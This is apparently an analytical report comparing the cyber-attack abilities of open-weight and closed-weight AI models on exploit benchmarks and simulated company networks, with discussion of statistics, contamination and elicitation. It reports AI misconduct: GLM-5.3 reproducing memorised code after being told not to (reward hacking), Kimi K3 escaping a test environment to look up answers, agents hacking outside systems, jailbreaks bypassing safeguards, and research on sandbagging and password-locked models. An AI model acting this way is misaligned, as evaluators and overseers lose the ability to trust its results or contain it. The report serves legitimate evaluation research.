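On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports may come from the testing rather than the models. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared with 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview in CAISI's report. Although Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2, it trailed the top by more percentage points than GLM-5.2 had, because the testers were now comparing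 it with stronger models.

The difference was clearest at the last milestone, arbitrary code execution. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. An attacker using Kimi K3 against V8 would have had a partly built exploit and would have needed the skill, or another tool, to finish it.

Kimi K3 did better in the simulated network. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. One of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average, roughly halfway through.

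In April, AISI announced that Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it once, about three months later. Kimi K3 was still less reliable than the two best closed-weight models, which by the time of the joint test were completing it in six and seven runs out of ten.

Press coverage showed the same split. The *South China Morning Post* headline on Shen's article put Kimi K3 "significantly below" its American rivals, while TechInformed's headline said the model had completed a simulated network attack. Both are accurate. The completed attack matters more to a company assessing whether it could be a victim, and the averages matter more to a government comparing national progress.

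### GLM-5.3, from four sides

Z.ai published the first figures on GLM-5.3 when it launched the model in August 2026, giving scores on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in open-source software. It had given no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.3 would need 160 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes, so many more people could run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

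Three outside assessments followed. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. On 29 September, Anthropic published a test in which models had to turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives these results as 12 and 14 per cent.

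A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test. Both failed in more than 85 per cent of attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but it is hard to say which result would benefit it. A close result supports the view that models this capable need restrictions, which Anthropic places on its own. But it also shows customers that a free download nearly matches a product Anthropic sells.

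Irregular's October report covered tests of longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. During these attacks, it gained access to protected services, set up alternative connections to move through networks, and coordinated operations on several machines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. In other tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code after being told not to.

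GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to an American model in Anthropic's result and far behind one in Irregular's, partly because they compared it with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which dates from April, four months before GLM-5.3, so a near-equal result fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. Irregular used GPT-6 Astra, which AISI's later tests suggest is much stronger than Mythos Preview on long attacks.

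The two companies also tested different skills. One tested exploit building and the other tested long network attacks, where GLM-5.2 had already been further behind. Irregular counts a scenario as completed after a single success, so its scoring doesn't measure reliability. Its 3 of 13 therefore isn't comparable to AISI's 3 of 10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which counts successful runs on one network.

### The December ranges

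AISI built its newer, harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on defending networks. In December, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three of these ranges. Both models had the same scaffold and set of standard hacking tools, and neither had internet access.

| | Doing Life | Doing Life Advanced | Zero Energy |
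|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small company | The same kind, with tighter security | Company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Planted route to the goal | Yes, 23 steps | Yes, 23 steps | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 runs | 1 of 10 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 runs | No successes | 0 of 12 runs |

Doing Life represents a small company that has followed basic security advice. It runs live antivirus, restricts login methods, and cryptographically signs network traffic so that it is harder for an intruder to alter or relay messages between machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. Faisal reports that, on average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

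On average, even the failed attempts came close to finishing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's seven ended at about step 19, and Mythos 5's eight at about step 18. Both models found ways around the antivirus software. AISI concluded that both can attack networks like this one on their own.

Doing Life Advanced is closer to an attack from the internet. The model starts outside the network with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website the designers left exposed. The machines inside have up-to-date patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges, so a stolen account gives an intruder less access. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack once. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21, and its average performance was comparable.

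Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, and Martin notes that AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for the failures. If a failed run cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The true figures may be higher, since a failed run can continue until it has used its whole budget of 200 million tokens. Either way, the sums are small enough that a low success rate offers little protection, because an attacker who doesn't mind which company they break into can try ten of them.

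Zero Energy is a different kind of test because its designers tried to leave attackers no route to the goal. They worked out how an attacker might get in, built defences against those attacks, and had the design reviewed for security. When they finished, nobody knew of a route that would work. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit such a route by itself.

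Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 put together a full attack in 12 attempts each. AISI took this to mean that neither can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

A week before the Kimi results, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved this simulated range in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) put the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Experts had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, only a little more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on much easier networks.

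### What "comparable" means

AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Mythos 5 in long attacks on simulated company networks. The two models succeeded about equally often, got about equally far when they failed, and both failed to complete the same range. Kimi K3.1 Pro had one more success than Mythos 5 on each Doing Life range, but with ten runs each, that is very weak evidence that it is the better model. With so few runs, AISI also could not rule out modest differences in either direction.

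The finding does not extend to building exploits, which AISI did not test in December. That is a large omission for Moonshot, because exploit building was Kimi K3's weakest area in July and the company says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3.1 Pro could well match Mythos 5 at getting through a network and still be far behind it at attacking a browser.

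This also does not put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the best closed-weight models of December. Mythos 5 represents the best of June 2026, and by December Anthropic itself had a more capable model. Results on Zero Energy show how much had changed since June. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had no successes in 24 runs, while the two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs.

Like The Last Ones, the new ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Everything ran on the company's own machines, without the cloud services that many real companies depend on. AISI said that the Doing Life results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. That caveat applies less to a small company with antivirus software and nobody watching the alerts, because its network is much like Doing Life.

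### The same gap at a higher level

The estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed-weight ones have changed less in 2026 than the models themselves:

| Estimate published | Tester | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, looking back | AISI | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months, all subjects |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
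| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4½ months |

Faisal calculates the December figure as the time between the releases of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI said the gap had "broadly held" since July. The 2026 figures don't suggest that open-weight models are about to catch up or that they are falling further behind in time.

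In July, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model with tested weights, matched closed-weight models from before the spring of 2026. It was not yet clear whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so for network attacks, matching a model from after the jump with the usual delay.

Even so, the gap in ability can grow while the gap in months stays steady, if the leading models improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run.

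The NCSC forecasts that open-weight models will match today's best closed-weight models in 2027, which fits the recent gap of four to seven months between the two. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. Anyone could then download a model able to find its own way through a network like Zero Energy, and each attempt would cost about as much as a restaurant meal if costs stay the same.

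That is an extrapolation from about a year and a half of results, and a few releases could prove it wrong. The latest improvement may be harder to reproduce than the spring one. A developer would also have to be willing to publish such a model, and Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max private. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It is not advising anyone to count on developers keeping such models private.

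## Could the scores overstate or misstate what the models can do?

The estimate that open-weight models trail closed-weight ones by four to seven months depends on test scores, and some of those scores are misleading. Certain tests probably overstate the models' ability to find flaws, because the code was in the models' training data. Many of the small differences between models could be due to chance. The broad comparisons are more reliable, because testers with different tasks and interests have reached similar results.

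### Remembered code

In one of Irregular's October 2026 tests, GLM-5.3 had to find vulnerabilities planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular reviewed the transcripts with the help of an AI agent. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined.

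Models are trained on a great deal of public open-source code. A model that has memorised the original version of a file can compare it with the version in the test, and the planted flaw will be among the differences. This is much easier than understanding the code well enough to recognise the flaw. It also helps little with undiscovered flaws in real software, because the memorised version already contains them.

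In some of those runs, the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached. Without it, the number of successes might have fallen by anywhere from almost nothing to four-fifths. The figure also does not directly apply to the three network attacks that GLM-5.3 completed, which Irregular tested separately.

Using memorised code broke no rules in that test. In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this a form of reward hacking, which means getting the expected answer by bypassing a rule the test depends on. A tester who checks only the answers would give the model full marks, so Irregular recommends also monitoring its reasoning and actions.

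Irregular has seen closed-weight models use memorised code too. Contamination may therefore inflate the scores of both open-weight and closed-weight models without changing the gap between them much. It would distort the gap if one group had memorised more of the test material.

Comparing a model's scores on public and private tests is one way to check whether the public scores overstate its ability. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had no private hacking benchmark, but it had one for software engineering, called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

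| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on the public test and by 19 on the private one, PortBench. The wider gap may only mean that PortBench is harder, because Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on PortBench. That pattern would fit contamination, but GPT-5.5 might also just be especially good at translating programs. The results cast more doubt on Z.ai's claim than on the public benchmark.

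For hacking, we have better evidence that contamination did not produce the ranking. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using public benchmarks, and AISI matched it to the same model using its own narrow tasks. If GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on the public benchmarks because it had memorised the answers, it should have done worse on AISI's tasks.

A model also can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's own attention. The model found several unknown bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Z.ai reported that trials with universities and Chinese security firms uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects (*Chinese AI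 Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Human specialists took part in those trials, so it is unclear how many the model would have found alone.

### Looked-up answers

A model can also look up a benchmark's answers during the test, as Kimi K3 did in August 2026 after escaping from a test environment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a string of incidents that summer, revealed by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked into outside systems.

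A score obtained this way does not measure the skill the benchmark was supposed to test. But breaking out of a restricted environment takes some of the same skills as an attack, so a tester who discovers an escape may have to discard the score and still conclude that the model is more dangerous than expected.

Tests with a fixed answer are the most vulnerable to copying, because the model only has to find the right string. ExploitBench's random checks stop a model from copying an answer, but it could still copy a published working exploit. AISI's December ranges had no internet connection, and a model had to take over the simulated machines to finish them, so a written solution alone would not have been enough.

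### What ten runs can show

On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two of ten. To see how much such a result reveals, suppose that a model has a true success rate p, the share of runs it would complete if AISI could repeat the test forever. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. A 95 per cent interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very unlikely. With a true rate of 7 per cent, a model would get three or more successes in ten only about 2.5 per cent of the time. With a true rate of 65 per cent, it would get three or fewer about equally rarely. Three successes in ten therefore fit any true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

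| Test | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 overlap so much that the test cannot rank the two models. If both had a true success rate of 25 per cent, they would still get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent would take about 290 runs of each model. At $42 a run, the Kimi K3.1 Pro runs alone would cost about $12,000.

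In AISI's spring test on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cited this as part of the evidence that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. That may well be true, but ten runs per model are too few to rule out a large difference in either direction.

A small sample can be enough to detect a very large difference. On Zero Energy, the intervals for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between their scores.

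Anthropic's test of exploit building used many more attempts, 410 per model, but these were ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. A model that can exploit a flaw once can probably do it again, and one that lacks the necessary idea may fail all ten times, so the 410 attempts are less informative than attempts on 410 different flaws would be.

Anthropic ran a second test of 100 tasks based on open-source projects, in which the model had to take control of what a program does next. Vonk gives the scores as 4 per cent for GLM-5.3, 6 per cent for Mythos Preview, and zero for both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic sees GLM-5.3's rise from zero as crossing a threshold. If each task had one attempt, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and GLM-5.2 never did. If two equally able models had four successes between them, the chance that all four would go to the newer one is about 6 per cent, so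 the result suggests a real advance but doesn't prove it.

### One benchmark standing in for all hacking

UK AISI / CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, although they had also run the model on The Last Ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give an idea of how much the choice of benchmark matters, because it ran that model on both ExploitBench and the capture-the-flag tasks in CTF-Archive. Converting each percentage to odds, and then to CAISI's scale on which 400 points are a tenfold difference, gives a rough estimate of the gap that each benchmark would show by itself:

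| GLM-5.2 compared with | Points behind on ExploitBench | Points behind on CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 280 | 190 |
| Opus 4.8 | 140 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 230 |

Using only ExploitBench would make GLM-5.2 look further behind the two Anthropic models and closer to OpenAI's. Relying on one benchmark could also overstate or understate Kimi K3's ability. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, which suggests that it was better at moving through a network than its failure to complete any V8 exploits would imply.

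### Why the ExploitBench figures disagree

Published ExploitBench results differ widely, mainly because they count different things and concern different models.

| Tester | Model | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July | GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | Flags captured |
| CAISI, 8 July | Mythos Preview | 57.2% | Flags captured |
| UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July | GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Flags captured |
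| UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution |
| UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July | Best American models | 20 of 41 on average | Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Overall score |
| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 | Attempts that produced a complete exploit |
| Anthropic, September | Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 | Attempts that produced a complete exploit |

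The two scores for GLM-5.2 are the hardest to explain, because the same American institute took part in both tests. Shen gives the later score as 24.4 per cent, which is three points from the earlier one. If all 16 flags apply to each of the 41 flaws, that difference is about 20 of 656 flags.

CAISI gave its score of 21.4 per cent a standard error of 0.9 points, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance. If the second score had a similar error, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The testers may have changed the scaffold, the budget or the way they ran the model, but neither report explains the difference.

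It is safest to compare models only within one report. In the joint test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and led GLM-5.2 by about eight points. Comparing Kimi K3's score with CAISI's earlier figure for GLM-5.2 would give a lead of almost 11 points. The error bars are not directly comparable either, because CAISI's chart of cyber scores shows one standard error and the joint report's chart shows 95 per cent intervals, which are about twice as wide.

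The rates of complete exploits differ even more. The best American models reached arbitrary code execution on about half the flaws in the joint test, while Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 14 per cent of its attempts in Anthropic's test. One reason is that the first figure is a share of flaws and the second is a share of attempts. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at each flaw, so its 56 successes could have come from as few as six flaws or as many as all 41.

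The tests also covered different American models. Those in the joint test captured many more flags on average than Mythos Preview did in CAISI's earlier test, so some of the difference in complete exploits is probably a real difference in ability.

The scaffold may account for some of the rest. CAISI's scaffold prompted models again when they stopped working, which can help or hurt a model. Anthropic ran its tests separately, so the same model could have scored differently in the two set-ups.

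GLM-5.3 captured 54.4 per cent of the flags in Z.ai's results and completed exploits in 12 per cent of Anthropic's attempts. These figures are also consistent, because a model can collect many flags for partial control and still rarely finish an exploit. Mythos Preview similarly captured 57.2 per cent of the flags in CAISI's test and completed exploits in 14 per cent of Anthropic's attempts. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on both measures.

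Kimi K3's score of zero looks like a real weakness when compared with GLM-5.3's result. A model that succeeded 12 per cent of the time would fail on all 41 flaws in fewer than one in a hundred runs of the test. Unless the different set-ups explain the gap, GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3 at finishing an exploit.

### Networks with nobody watching

After testing Mythos Preview in the spring, AISI concluded that test networks without defences would no longer be enough to tell the most capable models apart. By the joint test in July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones.

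The Last Ones includes an attack route that its designers planted, so they know that the attack is possible and that a failure is due to the model. But a success shows only that the model found a planted route.

The lack of defenders probably inflates the success rates more. Suppose each of the 23 steps in Doing Life had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who would then shut the attacker out. A model capable of every step would get through undetected about 31 per cent of the time, or 9 per cent if the chance per step were 10 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but they show how even mediocre monitoring can stop a long attack. The ranges also gave the models no reason to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well they could do so if they tried.

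Some of these objections don't apply to AISI's December ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro got past defensive software that The Last Ones lacked. AISI reported that the two OpenAI models found attack paths on Zero Energy, where the designers had not intentionally placed any. The objection about defenders still applies because, according to Faisal, neither people nor automated systems responded to the attacks.

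Harder ranges are also more difficult to set up correctly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error in Zero Energy gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That error may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 successes and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 12 failures, unless both models had the same advantage.

### Who gains from the results

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's case against how Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a free rival to the models Anthropic sells. They found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

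The safeguards comparison warrants more caution than the exploit counts, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's and chose the attacks. Other testers can check the GLM-5.3 exploit count, since the benchmark and the weights are public.

Anthropic had already been accused of exaggeration over Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence after sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised the GLM-5.3 warning on similar grounds, arguing that the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). These critics mainly disputed Anthropic's conclusions about the danger rather than the measured scores.

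Critics of restrictions have interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between the chief executives of Anthropic and Nvidia. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open American models, and Nvidia sells chips that can run them. Z.ai also has an interest, because it benefits from high scores. When it launched GLM-5.3, it reported 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent, but GLM-5.3 compares less well with Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

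CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and US officials used the Kimi K3 result to assert American leadership in AI. That is a reason to check how CAISI chooses and presents its comparisons, but not all of its findings have supported that message. Two weeks before the Kimi K3 report, it put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. AISI, which shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 test, is British, but it also relies on American developers for versions of their models without the usual filters.

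Results are more convincing when testers with different interests agree on them. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no model of its own to sell, assessed GLM-5.3 in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code. Z.ai, the model's developer, had claimed about the same improvement on ExploitBench.

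| Finding | Reported by | Support from other testers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 | CAISI | AISI, on its own narrow tasks |
| GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits | Z.ai | Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits | Anthropic | Z.ai's and CAISI's scores, taken together |
| GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking | CAISI | Irregular, on long attacks |
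| Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models | CAISI and AISI | Two governments, but one shared test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 in network attacks | AISI | None so far |

The agreement about GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is especially useful because Z.ai and Anthropic are competitors and CAISI has no product to sell. However, the agreement is indirect because the three did not use the same set-up.

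The finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 is the most important of these for defenders now, but it has the least support. Anyone with a suitable range and enough computing power can repeat the test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but repeating it on Mythos 5 under the same conditions requires Anthropic's help.

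## Could a published model have abilities that the tests miss?

A test score can also understate a model's abilities. In 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on questions about biological threats, and the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further on biology, the model beat the human experts' score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and a similar one on hacking.

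### Why a score is a lower bound

A score depends on the model and on how the tester elicits its ability, including the prompt, the scaffold, the budget and any further training. Write S(e) for the score a model gets with elicitation method e. Its capability C is the highest score that any allowed method would produce:

C = max S(e), taken over all allowed methods e.

A tester tries only a few methods, so the best score they see is at most C, leaving aside luck and memorised answers. Successes are therefore more informative than failures. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three attacks on Doing Life, so it can take over such a network. It also failed 12 times on Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with a different scaffold or a larger budget than AISI used.

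The amount of further training a test allows matters, because with enough of it almost any large model could learn to hack. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

A model may score below its capability because it refuses, because the tester did too little to bring out its ability, or because it deliberately underperforms. Testers can easily spot refusals in a transcript, but they may be unable to tell deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure.

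### Refusals

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks in the same check, so refusals probably had little to do with its low score on that benchmark. Other models held back just as little in the official tests:

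| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Exploit building | Never refused |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow tasks | Refused occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Exploit building and a network attack | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting either |
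| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Network attacks | Never refused |

Repeating a request is usually enough to get past occasional refusals like DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If a model refuses a task half the time, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is only about 3 per cent. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI did not need a jailbreak or any change to the model, Martin reports.

GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against most of the attacks that Fasano and colleagues tried. Even much stronger safeguards would have offered limited protection, because people can remove a model's own safeguards once its weights are public. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's at about $1,200. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

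### How hard the testers tried

AISI said in July that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to optimise their performance. An attacker who relies on one model has more reason to do so, and can adapt the scaffold to that model, give it better tools and let it run for longer. Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs of The Last Ones within a limit of 100 million tokens, and some of the other nine might have got further with a higher limit.

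OpenAI tested how much a more determined effort could improve one model's hacking. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, many from competitions for school and university students. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model could use a command line, common hacking tools and the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

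They then tested it on professional-level challenges that they had kept out of training and on five cyber ranges. The extra training raised the professional-level score slightly, by less than the margin of error. On the ranges, every model scored zero without hints. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model from earlier that year.

The changes that helped most in biology did little for hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model did not try to search in 74 per cent of cases, and searching helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

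Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and had it choose between several possible next steps. None of these additional methods improved its score by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts had more potential, but they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. Somebody searching source code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention.

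Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in biology, but only with o3 in hacking. They did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they say they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. The study therefore does not measure how much hacking ability fine-tuning would bring out in a Chinese model.

The results are mildly reassuring for testers who only prompt models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks, and prompting seems to have brought out most of its hacking ability. Chinese developers now train their models for similar work. But the training set was small, with only 264 puzzles, and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The ranges were also too hard to reveal a modest improvement, since every model failed them without hints.

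A year later, Z.ai gained much more from further training. TMTPost's *实测GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from additional training. If so, additional training also produced its large gain in exploit building.

Z.ai may have taught GLM-5.2's successor new skills rather than drawn out ability that GLM-5.2 already had. Either way, CAISI's July test could not show what two more months of training would achieve. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so other groups with the expertise, practice tasks and computing power could also have trained it further. A government that wants to know what attackers could make of an open-weight model would need to try some of this training itself. CAISI's and AISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe no such training.

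### Models trained to hide an ability

A developer could train a model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers study the problem by building models with hidden abilities and checking whether detection methods find them.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless they received a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of correct answers was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on one kind of task could also unlock abilities on other kinds, including some locked with different passwords. A few examples are usually far too few to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a large jump in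 the score after such fine-tuning suggests that the model already had the skill.

When the researchers had no correct examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning also often worked. It can fail if the model almost never succeeds, because there are then too few successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning is also less reliable when nobody can supply good examples, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

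Hacking suits these methods relatively well. Testers can use solved puzzles and published exploits as examples, and a program can check whether an exploit works. Examples of complete network attacks are harder to find, but a tester could use another model's successful runs.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder detection test run by AISI. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Studying only the models' answers failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Studying their internal activity looked more promising, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could mislead the investigators.

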